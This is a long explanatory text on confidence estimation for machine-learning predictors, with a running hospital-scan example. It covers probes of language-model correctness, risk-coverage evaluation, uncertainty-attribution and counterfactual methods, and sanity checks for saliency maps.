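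The general estimator did better than the specific estimators on MMLU, with an average AUROC over the eight models of 0.866 against 0.825. Both kinds had a calibration error below 0.03. On Phi-3-mini, a model whose answers it had never seen, the general estimator had an AUROC of 0.876, against 0.853 for an estimator trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. When Llama-3-70B, a much larger model, judged its own answers by the same yes-or-no method, its AUROC was 0.584, against 0.849 for the general estimator on those answers. This last comparison favors the general estimator, because Llama-3-70B had no training on a record of its mistakes.

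Xiao and colleagues also tested which information the general estimator needed. For answers by Llama-3.1-8B, the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.781. Adding the letter of the chosen option raised it to 0.852, and adding the full wording of the response raised it to 0.890. Removing the name of the answering model from the version that used the question and chosen letter barely changed the AUROC, lowering it from 0.852 to 0.847.

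In the most important experiment for explanation, Xiao and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own errors better than other models can. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict their own correctness and each other's. The table gives AUROC.

| Whose answers | Who predicts | From the question alone | With the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Itself | 0.720 | 0.791 |
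| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.737 | 0.790 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Itself | 0.728 | 0.775 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.703 | 0.804 |

Neither model was consistently better than the other at predicting whether its own answers were correct. When Qwen could read Llama's responses, it predicted their correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly and Llama answered 66%.

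### Hard questions and internal failures

If an outside model can predict errors this well, the estimator may be learning only which questions are hard and which responses look wrong, and nothing about what happens inside the predictor. A scan estimator could likewise learn that blurred scans are difficult for any network. Explaining its scores would then reveal little about this particular predictor.

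Even an estimator that reads the predictor's activations may learn only difficulty. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, and researchers have reported probes that predict correctness from the first few words of an answer. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why a high AUROC does not settle what such a probe has learned. AUROC compares pairs of right and wrong answers. Some pairs consist of two attempts at the same question, and the rest involve different questions:

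overall AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

Here λ is the share of pairs that come from the same question. A score that depends only on the question ties on all of those pairs, so its AUROC within questions is exactly 0.5. It can still have a high overall AUROC by ranking easy questions above hard ones. If a study collects one answer per question, λ is zero, and we cannot tell from the overall AUROC whether the probe detects anything about the attempt itself.

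Bulut tested this on 192,000 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A measure of problem difficulty had an AUROC of 0.873 without using anything from the attempt it was predicting. He also rebuilt a published probe that reads the first four tokens, or word fragments, of an answer. It reached 0.849 overall, but only 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem, which is no better than guessing. In his own experiment with two small models, he found no detectable gain from early activations either, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one.

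*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) does find some information that is specific to the model. The researchers trained probes to predict a model's correctness from its own activations or from another model's. On full test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage, as Xiao and colleagues would expect. But the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so another model's activations could serve as a substitute.

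Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than the other model's activations did, closing about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC. They found no such advantage in mathematics. They suggest that answering a factual question correctly depends on what the particular model can recall, while solving a mathematics problem depends mainly on the problem.

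*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split for a model that runs its layers repeatedly. Across questions, the model's activations predicted correctness about as well as features of the question did. Between two answers to the same question, the activations still contained a signal of correctness, contrary to Bulut's result for a different model.

Difficulty also depends on who is answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted success from activations recorded before a model began its answer, with AUROC above 0.7 in most settings. The longer the model reasoned, the less the questions that were hard for it matched the ones that are hard for people. The scans that a hospital's doctors find hard may therefore not be the ones its predictor gets wrong.

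Two further findings are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they may seem. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia questions and found that the probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, more accurately than the models' own statements of confidence did. They take this as a sign of something deeper than quirks of one dataset, but a probe that detected the general difficulty of questions would also work across datasets. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behaviour better than other models' explanations do, but predicting what a model will answer is a different task from predicting whether the answer is right.

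Current evidence suggests that most of what these estimators learn doesn't require access to the predictor's internals, and that the small part that does varies by task. A developer can measure that part by training the same estimator twice more, once on the input alone and once on another model's activations. Only the original estimator's improvement over both can come from information specific to the predictor.

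### Risk and coverage

The developer should test an estimator on cases that neither it nor the predictor saw in training. AUROC measures how well the estimator ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A hospital that acts on the score also needs to know the coverage, which is the share of cases on which the system keeps its answer, and the risk, which is the share of those kept answers that are wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk, and a risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

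The screening flag sorts 10,000 scans into two groups, so a hospital that wants a coverage other than 80% has to choose at random within a group. On average it would get these results:

| Coverage | Answers kept | Errors among them | Risk | Risk with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 650 | 7.2% | 0% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 300 | 3.75% | 0% |
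| 40% | 4,000 | 150 | 3.75% | 0% |

If the hospital tolerates a risk of 5%, it can keep about 8,333 answers. No threshold can lower the risk to 2%, because the flag doesn't rank the unflagged scans. Sending another 4,000 of those scans to doctors would halve the number of errors among the answers the hospital keeps, but the risk would stay at 3.75%. A finer-grained score might do better here even with the same AUROC.

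The area under the curve averages risk over all levels of coverage. It is 0.044 for the flag, 0.100 for a random ranking and 0.005 for a perfect ranking, which is above zero because full coverage includes every error. An accurate predictor has a small area even with a poor estimator, so *A Canary in the Neural Mine* subtracts the perfect ranking's area before comparing predictors. This would leave 0.039 for the flag.

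Coverage at a fixed risk is often easier to interpret. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, the general estimator allowed 30.0% more coverage at a 5% risk than Llama-3-70B's own confidence, and 10.8% more than a specific estimator.

Calibration needs a separate check. If the system reports 65% confidence for flagged scans and 96.25% for unflagged ones, its expected calibration error on these 10,000 scans is zero, because those percentages match its accuracy in each group. That result doesn't show whether the percentages will hold at another hospital.

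### Testing on unfamiliar data

Suppose a second hospital with different scanners adopts the system and keeps the same threshold. The estimator again flags 2,000 of 10,000 scans, but now the predictions are wrong for 1,000 of the flagged scans and 800 of the 8,000 unflagged ones.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.08 |
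| Risk among unflagged answers | 3.75% | 10% |

AUROC falls only a little, and flagged answers are still five times as likely to be wrong as unflagged ones. But the risk among the answers no doctor checks has nearly tripled, which a developer who reported only AUROC would miss.

Real estimators can fail in the same way. Xiao and colleagues trained their general estimator on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA. It ranked answers as well as an estimator trained on TriviaQA itself, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895, but its percentages were less accurate, with a calibration error of 0.105 against 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

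Distribution shift can also damage the confidence ranking. Rajendran and LeVine tested a network trained only on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, none of which is a number, on a mix of CIFAR-10 images and images of house numbers. When house numbers made up 90% of the images, the network's top class probability picked out the CIFAR-10 images with an average precision of 0.458, compared with 0.868 for ALICE, which explicitly checks whether an image resembles the training data.

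No method is a safe default. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* cites a medical-imaging benchmark in which no confidence score was best in every setting under distribution shift. Before relying on the flag, the second hospital would need to collect confirmed answers for images from its own scanners, keep the threshold fixed, and measure ranking, calibration and risk separately.

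### Confident errors

The system accepts the first hospital's 300 confident errors without anyone asking for an explanation. Even if someone asked, the estimator's scores could explain only why those answers looked safe. These errors also distort the explanations of the other errors. Suppose the predictor's 1,000 errors have two causes, blur and a rare tumour that resembles scar tissue, and the estimator is much better at detecting blur.

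| Cause | All errors | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred scan | 600 | 550 | 50 |
| Rare tumour | 400 | 150 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |

Even a perfect explanation of the flagged errors would attribute 79% of them to blur, but blur causes 60% of all errors and only 17% of those that reach patients unchecked. A developer who followed the explanation would buy better scanners and leave most of the dangerous, unchecked errors in place.

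A better estimator reduces the number of confident errors but may not be able to eliminate them. Ashuach and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chi and colleagues, which found that when language models recall a false fact, their internal states look the same as when they recall a true one. An estimator that reads those states therefore cannot detect these errors.

To find confident errors, the hospital has to check scans that the estimator did not flag. Rereading a random 400 of the 8,000 unflagged scans would turn up about 15 errors, if the doctors recognise them. That is roughly 27 readings per error, compared with three for flagged scans. The developer can add these errors to the estimator's training record and compare their causes with those of the flagged errors.

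## Getting reasons out of a confidence estimator

A doctor who sees a low confidence score knows to reread the scan, but not what to look for. Four techniques can supply a reason for the score, and each one addresses a different question:

- Uncertainty attribution: which features of this case make the model uncertain?
- Counterfactual explanation: what would have to change for the model to be certain?
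- Local surrogate: what simple rule separates accepted cases from withheld ones near this case?
- Readable error classifier: under what conditions, described in familiar terms, does the predictor tend to be wrong?

The error classifier always learns from a record of mistakes. The other techniques explain whatever uncertainty score the developer gives them, so the reasons they produce are relevant to errors only if that score is.

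### Which features make the model uncertain

The simplest approach is to apply an ordinary feature attribution method to the uncertainty score instead of the answer. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, argue that this misses a lot when the score comes from an ensemble, a group of models that perform the same task. The score is then usually the variance of the models' predictions. Variance depends on products of predictions, so two features can create uncertainty together or cancel it. Their method has four steps:

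1. Get a prediction from every model in the ensemble.
2. Use an existing attribution method to divide each prediction among the input features.
3. For each feature, compute the variance of its attributions across the models.
4. For each pair of features, compute the covariance, which is positive if their attributions tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls.

Suppose three models predict a risk score from two features, A and B.

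| | Attribution to A | Attribution to B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Model 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Variance | 0.06 | 0.0067 | 0.0267 |

The variance for A alone is more than twice the variance of the predictions. The models that give A a larger contribution give B a smaller one, so their disagreements partly cancel. The covariance is −0.02, and it counts twice, once for A with B and once for B with A:

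0.06 + 0.0067 + 2 × (−0.02) = 0.0267

Per-feature variances therefore don't necessarily add up to the uncertainty. The full set of variances and covariances does, if each model's attributions add up to its prediction. But 100 features form 4,950 pairs, far too many for a doctor to read.

Bley and colleagues consider two ways to shorten the explanation. One keeps the variances and drops the covariances, which gives 0.06 for A and 0.0067 for B. The other divides the covariance terms equally between the two features, which gives 0.04 for A and −0.0133 for B. Unlike the first pair, these scores add up to 0.0267, but they show B reducing uncertainty instead of adding a little. Both lists are correct, because the models disagree about B and that disagreement offsets part of their disagreement about A. A doctor who sees only one list learns only one of these facts. Bley and colleagues found that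 the variances alone did better in their tests of faithfulness.

They also used the method to find out what a training set lacked. They removed every picture with a hat from a set of celebrity photographs and trained five networks on the rest to classify the photographs as male or female, and did the same with eyeglasses. The uncertainty attributions highlighted the hats and glasses. Further training on the missing pictures reduced the uncertainty there and raised accuracy from 98.0% to 98.3% for hats and from 97.9% to 98.2% for glasses. The researchers analysed the 100 pictures with the omitted feature whose uncertainty fell most after the extra training, which favoured the method.

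The covariances were useful in a study of German electricity prices. During a storm in February 2020, an ensemble of ten networks was very uncertain about the next day's prices. The analysis showed strong interactions around midnight between high renewable production and low demand. This suggested that the gap between demand and renewable production was driving the uncertainty, although the networks did not receive that gap as an input. Over the whole month, uncertainty tended to be higher when the gap was smaller. The gap's role would have been much harder to notice from separate scores for production and demand.

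Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) set out the conditions for this arithmetic in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*. The attribution method must be linear in the prediction, divide it up completely and give the same result each time. Versions of the popular methods LIME and SHAP that rely on random sampling don't qualify. The models in the ensemble must also disagree, because if they are all confident in the same wrong answer, the variance is close to zero and there is almost nothing to attribute.

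### Shapley values for uncertainty

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) presents an attribution method that works with any uncertainty score, including the output of a separate confidence estimator. Its opening example is an outcome whose mean is the input X and whose standard deviation is the input Z. Ordinary attribution credits the prediction entirely to X, although Z determines how far off the prediction is likely to be.

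Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are features and the payoff is uncertainty. The method measures how the expected uncertainty changes when each feature becomes known, then averages that change over all possible orderings of the features.

In this invented example, a scan is blurred and comes from an old scanner. The table gives expected entropy in bits, so an even split scores 1.

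| What is known about the scan | Expected uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| It is blurred | 0.8 |
| It comes from an old scanner | 0.6 |
| Both | 1.0 |

Blur adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes after the scanner, so its Shapley value is 0.35. The scanner adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.5, the difference between this scan's uncertainty and the average scan's. They add up because the averaging rule, by convention, splits the joint effect of blur and scanner equally, much as Bley and colleagues' second summary splits the covariance.

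In one experiment, Watson and colleagues came close to explaining a confidence estimator. They simulated data with ten features, five that determined the expected outcome and five that determined how much the outcome varied around it. They trained one model to predict the outcome and a second to predict the size of the first model's errors, then computed Shapley values for both. Each model's values clustered around zero for the five features irrelevant to its predictions.

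In this artificial case, the predictor and the error model relied on different features. The explanation of the error model therefore correctly identified where the errors came from, but it did not show how the predictor reached its answers.

The method can also attribute aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. It needs no confirmed outcomes once an uncertainty score exists. When Watson and colleagues added noise to one feature in the test cases of four real datasets, the attributions identified the altered feature.

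The main drawback is the number of combinations, which doubles with every added feature. With 40 features there are more than 500 billion, so developers use only a sample. Just over 0.1% of the combinations carry half the total weight, but covering 90% of the weight requires more than half of them. The developer must also fill in plausible values for the features that are not yet "known". If the resulting case is unrealistic, the attribution may reflect how the model behaves on inputs it would never receive.

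*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a forecast has several outputs, explaining each one separately gives a score of zero to a feature that affects only how the outputs depend on each other. Suppose a flu warning makes nurses' absences on Monday and Tuesday more likely to rise together, without making either day's figure less certain. Separate attributions would omit the warning, although it matters to a planner who hopes to cover Monday's gaps with Tuesday's staff. Koenen and colleagues instead attribute Tuesday's uncertainty given Monday's figure. Adding this to Monday's attribution gives the attribution for the whole forecast.

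### Words that lower confidence

For a text classifier, an ordinary explanation of the answer may already contain the reasons for doubt. Chen, Du and Ji (2022), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, score each word by removing it:

contribution = confidence with the word − confidence without it

A negative score means the word lowers confidence. In one film review, which the model correctly classified as positive with 69% confidence, the words with the lowest scores were "dreadful" and "hard". Removing them raised the confidence to 93%.

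In film reviews, the words that lowered confidence were often strong signs of the opposite answer, such as "bad" in a review classified as positive. Others were negations such as "not", which weren't among the main words supporting either answer. A list of the most important words for an answer would therefore leave out some of the reasons for doubt. In an evaluation by Chen and colleagues, 71% of participants wanted to see the words that lowered confidence as well.

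However, a change that raises the model's confidence may not correct its answer. If the model wrongly classifies a negative review as positive, removing "dreadful" makes the model more confident in its mistake. The word explains the low confidence, but it is also evidence that the model should have given more weight.

### A similar case the model would be certain about

An attribution can highlight a blurred region, but it doesn't show what a clear version would look like. In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) present Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), a method that looks for the smallest plausible change to the input that would make the model certain.

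Changing the pixels directly works badly, because a network can become certain about an image that looks like noise to a person. CLUE therefore searches through a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic examples from a short list of numbers called a code:

1. Convert the uncertain input into a code.
2. Generate an input from the code and measure the predictor's uncertainty about it.
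3. Add a penalty for the distance between the generated input and the original.
4. Adjust the code to lower the total, and repeat for up to 35 steps.
5. Show the person what changed between the original and the final version.

If x₀ is the original input and x(z) is the input generated from code z, the search minimises

uncertainty about x(z) + distance between x(z) and x₀

For one ambiguous handwritten digit, the search produced a similar digit with a corrected lower part. Starting the search from slightly different codes can produce other explanations of the same case.

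In the main experiments, this formula did not require the predictor's answer to stay the same or move towards the right one. A blurred scan of a patient with a tumour could therefore become a clear scan with no tumour. The new scan would correctly show what made the predictor uncertain, but it would mislead a doctor who took it for a restored version of the original.

Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on five datasets, using roughly the 20% most uncertain cases in each. To find out whether a change removed real uncertainty, they generated artificial data from a model whose true probabilities they could calculate. They combined the uncertainty removed and the size of the change into a score from 0 (best) to 1. On handwritten digits with 784 pixels, CLUE scored 0.26 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.27 for aleatoric uncertainty. A method that replaces selected features scored 0.38 and 0.50,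 and moving each pixel in the direction that lowers uncertainty fastest scored 0.66 and 0.68.

CLUE's advantage was less consistent on simpler data. It was best or tied for best in five of the ten comparisons, and the method that replaces features did better on a law-student dataset with only four features.

The user study tested whether the explanations helped people predict the model's uncertainty. Participants saw one case the model was uncertain about and a similar case it was certain about, then judged whether it would be certain about a third. The 18 questions covered law students' performance and criminal reoffending. Participants were machine-learning graduate students in four groups of ten, and each group saw cases the model was certain about from a different source.

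| Source of the certain case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.22% |
| Chosen by another person | 62.22% |
| Chosen at random | 61.67% |
| Changing features in the direction that lowers uncertainty fastest | 52.78% |

This is good evidence that people can use a counterfactual to learn where a model will be uncertain. It is weaker evidence about failures, because participants didn't have to judge whether any answer was right or decide what to do about it. Counterfactuals can also be hard to interpret. In one question, the uncertain and certain cases differed in race, past reoffending and number of previous convictions, so a participant couldn't tell from that pair which difference mattered most.

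The explanation also depends on the generative model. When Antorán and colleagues used a weak generative model, converting an image of a digit into a code and back was enough to make the predictor less uncertain about it. CLUE then highlighted details that the generative model could not reproduce, whether or not they had caused the uncertainty. A hospital could face this problem with rare tumours, which a generative model may replace with something more common.

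Antorán and colleagues come close to proposing explaining a predictor's uncertainty instead of its answer when the predictor is uncertain. They argue that an uncertain answer may depend on accidents of training, such as the network's random starting point, so explaining it can be misleading. When the predictor is confident, they would explain the answer with an ordinary attribution. If a confident answer is wrong, the user would therefore get an explanation of the answer but not of the uncertainty.

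Comparing a case with real examples requires no generative model. *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* scores a numerical prediction using the most similar cases in the training data. The score falls if those cases are far from the new one, or if their true outcomes are far from the prediction. A plot shows the new case beside those similar cases. For a shop with a score of 0.091 out of 1, the plot showed that the shop was much larger than the most similar shops in the training data and spent more on advertising, so its true sales were probably higher than predicted. The reasons are easy to check because the score consists of two distances. With more than 15 features, though, the method first compresses the data with a neural network, which makes the distances harder to interpret.

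### A simple rule around one withheld answer

Some people need to know why a model abstained. A doctor whose system withholds an answer may want to know why the scan's confidence score fell below the threshold. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) notes that there is little research on explaining abstentions.

Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, started with a predictor that is already fairly readable. It stores a few typical examples of each class, called prototypes, and gives a new case the class of the nearest one. One of its confidence scores is

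(distance to the nearest prototype of another class − distance to the nearest prototype) / (sum of the two distances)

If a scan is at distance 4 from a "tumour" prototype and distance 6 from a "no tumour" prototype, the score is (6 − 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.2. This is below a threshold of 0.3, so the system withholds its answer. The explanation is the smallest change to the features that would raise the score to 0.3, and standard optimisation methods can find it efficiently.

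Keeping the explanation short can hide causes. On breast cancer data with 30 features, explanations for this score changed 12.7 features on average, compared with 4.2 for a score based on distance to the boundary between classes. In a separate test, the researchers added noise to a random 30% of the features and explained the cases that the system then withheld. The longer explanations included 99% of the altered features, and the shorter ones 45%. A baseline that used the nearest accepted training case found all of them, but only because that case differed in every feature.

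Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, extended the idea to any predictor and any rule for abstaining. Their method treats both as a sealed box:

1. Generate many slightly altered versions of the withheld case.
2. Record whether the system accepts or withholds each one.
3. Fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, to those decisions.
4. Report the features that the tree relies on, or the smallest change that would move the case to an accepted branch.

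For a blurred scan, a surrogate decision tree might consist of the rule "abstain if sharpness is below 0.4". The tree doesn't need to be good at detecting tumours, because it imitates only the decision to abstain, and only for scans similar to this one.

The tree can fail even at this limited task. If it classes the original case as accepted, its rules can't explain why the system withheld the answer. In experiments with four datasets and three kinds of predictor, the share of withheld cases that the tree also classed as withheld ranged from 31% for one kind of predictor on liver data to 100% for another on breast cancer data. A developer should check how the tree classes each case before showing anyone the reasons.

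The explanations were short, with the trees relying on about one to five features and the counterfactuals changing about one. When Artelt and colleagues added noise to 30% of the features, the trees identified 18% to 58% of the altered features and the counterfactuals identified 4% to 50%. These figures may understate the method's quality, because noise in one feature alone could have triggered the abstention. The researchers did not test whether either kind of explanation helps people.

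Exact methods can give stronger guarantees for simple predictors. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) looks for the smallest set of feature values that makes a linear model abstain, whatever the other features' values. A surrogate's rule has no such guarantee, but it can be obtained for a complex network.

### A readable classifier of errors

A developer looking at the screening model's 1,000 errors wants to know what they have in common. Reading thousands of explanations of single cases would be slow and might not reveal a pattern. The developer could instead train a second model to predict, from features that people understand, whether the screening model's answer is right or wrong.

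In *Accountable Error Characterization*, Misra, Liu and Mahmud (2021) did this for a network that classified text as positive, neutral or negative. They applied the network, which was trained on film reviews, to 11,664 tweets about airlines. It classified 60.09% correctly, leaving 4,655 errors to learn from.

They took all the errors and an equal number of correct answers, set aside 20% for testing, and trained a random forest on the rest. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs included counts of emotional words, questions, thanks, and mentions of times and organisations, along with grammatical relations between words.

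The test was to find as many errors as possible among the tweets with the highest error scores. The table compares the error classifier with the network's own uncertainty.

| Tweets selected | Share wrong, network's uncertainty | Share wrong, error classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 70% |
| 20 | 75% | 80% |
| 30 | 77% | 83% |
| 40 | 75% | 83% |
| 50 | 74% | 76% |

The error classifier did better than the network's uncertainty from 20 tweets onwards, but the gains were small. At 50 tweets, the classifier found 38 errors, compared with 37 using the network's uncertainty. Half of the test tweets were errors by design, compared with 40% of the original collection, so both methods would find fewer errors per 50 tweets in normal use. The classifier's probabilities would also need recalibration.

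The error classifier's main advantage is that its features have names. One tweet complained of being "on hold for 90 minutes". The network classified it as neutral, and the error classifier gave an 82% chance that this was wrong. Mentions of time were among its highly ranked features. A developer can reasonably hypothesize that the network learned little from film reviews about how customers complain of delays.

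The ranking alone doesn't establish that hypothesis. It shows that a feature helps separate errors from correct answers, but not whether the feature makes errors more or less likely, or which other features it combines with. For example, "thanks" is also on the list, and it could signal sarcasm that the network gets wrong or simple praise that it gets right. Misra and colleagues have made only part of the estimator interpretable, because the random forest's inputs are readable but the combined votes of its trees are not.

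### Concepts found inside the predictor

Images rarely come with named features, and a single activation inside a network seldom stands for one thing a doctor could name. In *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to extract readable features from the activations of segmentation models, which mark the pixels that belong to a tumour. The "feeling" in the title is a metaphor for internal patterns that accompany failures.

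Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations using a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Ma and colleagues call these features concepts. They built the failure detector as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on each of six layers of the segmentation model, with 1,536 concepts per layer.
2. Compare each predicted outline with the correct one, and count the case as a failure if they overlap too little.
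3. Train XGBoost, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence, to predict failures from the concepts.
4. Rank the concepts by importance and map where each is active in the image.

Each concept was named by comparing the area where it was active with areas that experts had labelled. A match was accepted if the overlap was at least half of the combined area. Two radiologists agreed with every label in a representative set. Failed cases had fewer active concepts and weaker activations. In one example, a concept matching the prostate's outer zone was active in both a successful case and a failed one, but a tumour concept was strong only in the successful case.

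The detector had an AUROC of 0.736 on 158 prostate scans from a dataset it had not seen in training, compared with 0.500 for top probability and 0.531 for entropy. But the detector, unlike these output-based scores, was trained on labelled failures. A fairer comparison would include a second network, such as ConfidNet, trained on the same failures. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the concepts and how much from the labels.

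The more readable versions of the estimator were less accurate. The XGBoost version had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 63.5%. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted concepts, scored 59.2%, and a single decision tree scored 58.7%. Some of the most predictive concepts also had no meaning that people could identify. The developer can keep those concepts and lose part of the explanation, or remove them and probably detect fewer failures.

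Even the readable concepts may explain less than they seem to. If the model misses a tumour, saying that the tumour concept was weak nearly restates the failure, and the developer still doesn't know why the concept was weak. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures which concepts occur with failures, not what causes the failures.

### Access, cost and scope

The four techniques differ in what a developer must have before using them. Uncertainty attribution and the error classifier each have two rows in the table because the two versions of each have very different requirements.

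| Technique | Access needed | Main cost | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble attribution (Bley and colleagues) | Every model in the ensemble, usually with its internals | One ordinary attribution per model | One case |
| Shapley attribution (Watson and colleagues) | Uncertainty scores for altered inputs | Combinations that double with each feature, unless sampled | One case |
| Counterfactual (Antorán and colleagues) | The predictor's internals and a generative model | Training the generative model, then a search per case | One case |
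| Local surrogate (Artelt and colleagues) | Decisions to accept or withhold altered inputs | Many queries and a new tree per case | The neighbourhood of one case |
| Error classifier with named features (Misra and colleagues) | Inputs, answers and confirmed outcomes | Collecting errors and choosing features | A pattern across cases |
| Error classifier with internal concepts (Ma and colleagues) | Activations and confirmed outcomes | New autoencoders for each cancer type and 40% more time per image | A pattern, with a score for each case |

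A hospital that buys a sealed system can use the Shapley method if the system reports an uncertainty score, or a local surrogate if it reports only whether it withheld an answer. Once the hospital has confirmed outcomes, it can also train an error classifier on named features. The other methods need the vendor's cooperation.

Averaging the attributions from single cases may not reveal a pattern, because the same feature can mean different things in different cases. A patient's age means the same thing in every record, but a given pixel may show tumour in one scan and bone in another. To show that hats caused uncertainty across many photographs, Bley and colleagues used a dataset in which people had already outlined the hats. Wang and colleagues, who score each feature by how badly a network reconstructs it, have an easier task with medical records, where every feature has a name.

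The choice also determines which errors the developer can learn about. In the earlier example of blurred scans and a rare tumour, explanations of the flagged scans would point mainly to blur. An error classifier trained on all 1,000 confirmed errors could also learn to detect errors on the rare tumour, but only if its inputs included a feature that distinguishes the tumour from scar tissue.

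## Testing whether the reasons are true of the model

An explanation of a low confidence score can be convincing and false. Most techniques for explaining uncertainty are methods for explaining answers, applied to a different output, so they share the weaknesses researchers have found in those methods since 2018.

### Explanations that barely depend on the model

A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn as a picture that highlights the pixels said to matter most. Developers often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, instead checked whether a map would change if the network had learned something else. They proposed two tests:

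- Randomise the model. Replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redraw the map after each step.
- Randomise the labels. Shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network to memorise them, and compare its maps with the original network's.

If a map reflects what the original network learned, it should change substantially in both tests. Maps based on the plain gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals, stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any trained model.

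Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. A bird's outline stayed visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. A person looking at the outline could easily miss that the pattern of positive and negative values had lost all correlation with the original map almost as soon as the top layers were random.

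*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that these results depend on the task. When a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object. The paper used images with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained a separate network to name each one, so a correct map had to highlight a different object for each network. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test.

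Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomising the weights, and concluded that the maps show what the model sees. The test can't support that conclusion, because although a map that doesn't depend on the weights must be unfaithful, one that changes with them can still misrepresent them.

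### Looking for a flaw nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested a more practical use of explanations, which is to detect misleading signals that a model relies on. They added each signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to training images from only one class. One network, for example, learned to classify hand X-rays tagged "MGH" as those of children before puberty. The researchers called a network flawed if adding the signal switched more than 85% of its other answers to that class, and sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

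The table gives results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. The similarity score is 1 for identical images, and the researchers treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network's map and the tag's true position | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's map and the tag's true position | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
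| The two networks' maps on X-rays without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag for the flawed network and, only somewhat less, for the sound network, which did not use the tag. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag would therefore have trouble telling whether the network was flawed.

An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at X-rays without one. On those, three of the four methods gave maps that were only weakly similar between the two networks, so the flaw did affect the maps. But she would normally have only one network and no sound copy to compare it with. For the blurred background, none of the methods was reliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

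They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for flawed classifiers:

| Explanation shown | Participants not warned about signals | Participants warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
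| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Only the group that used TCAV after a warning clearly rejected the flawed classifiers. Without a warning, the explanations just made people less enthusiastic about them. TCAV measures how much a network's answer depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as "stripes", so somebody must suspect the concept first.

Explaining a confidence estimator might not reveal the model's reliance on the tag either, because relying on the tag produces right answers as long as the tag and the age group occur together.

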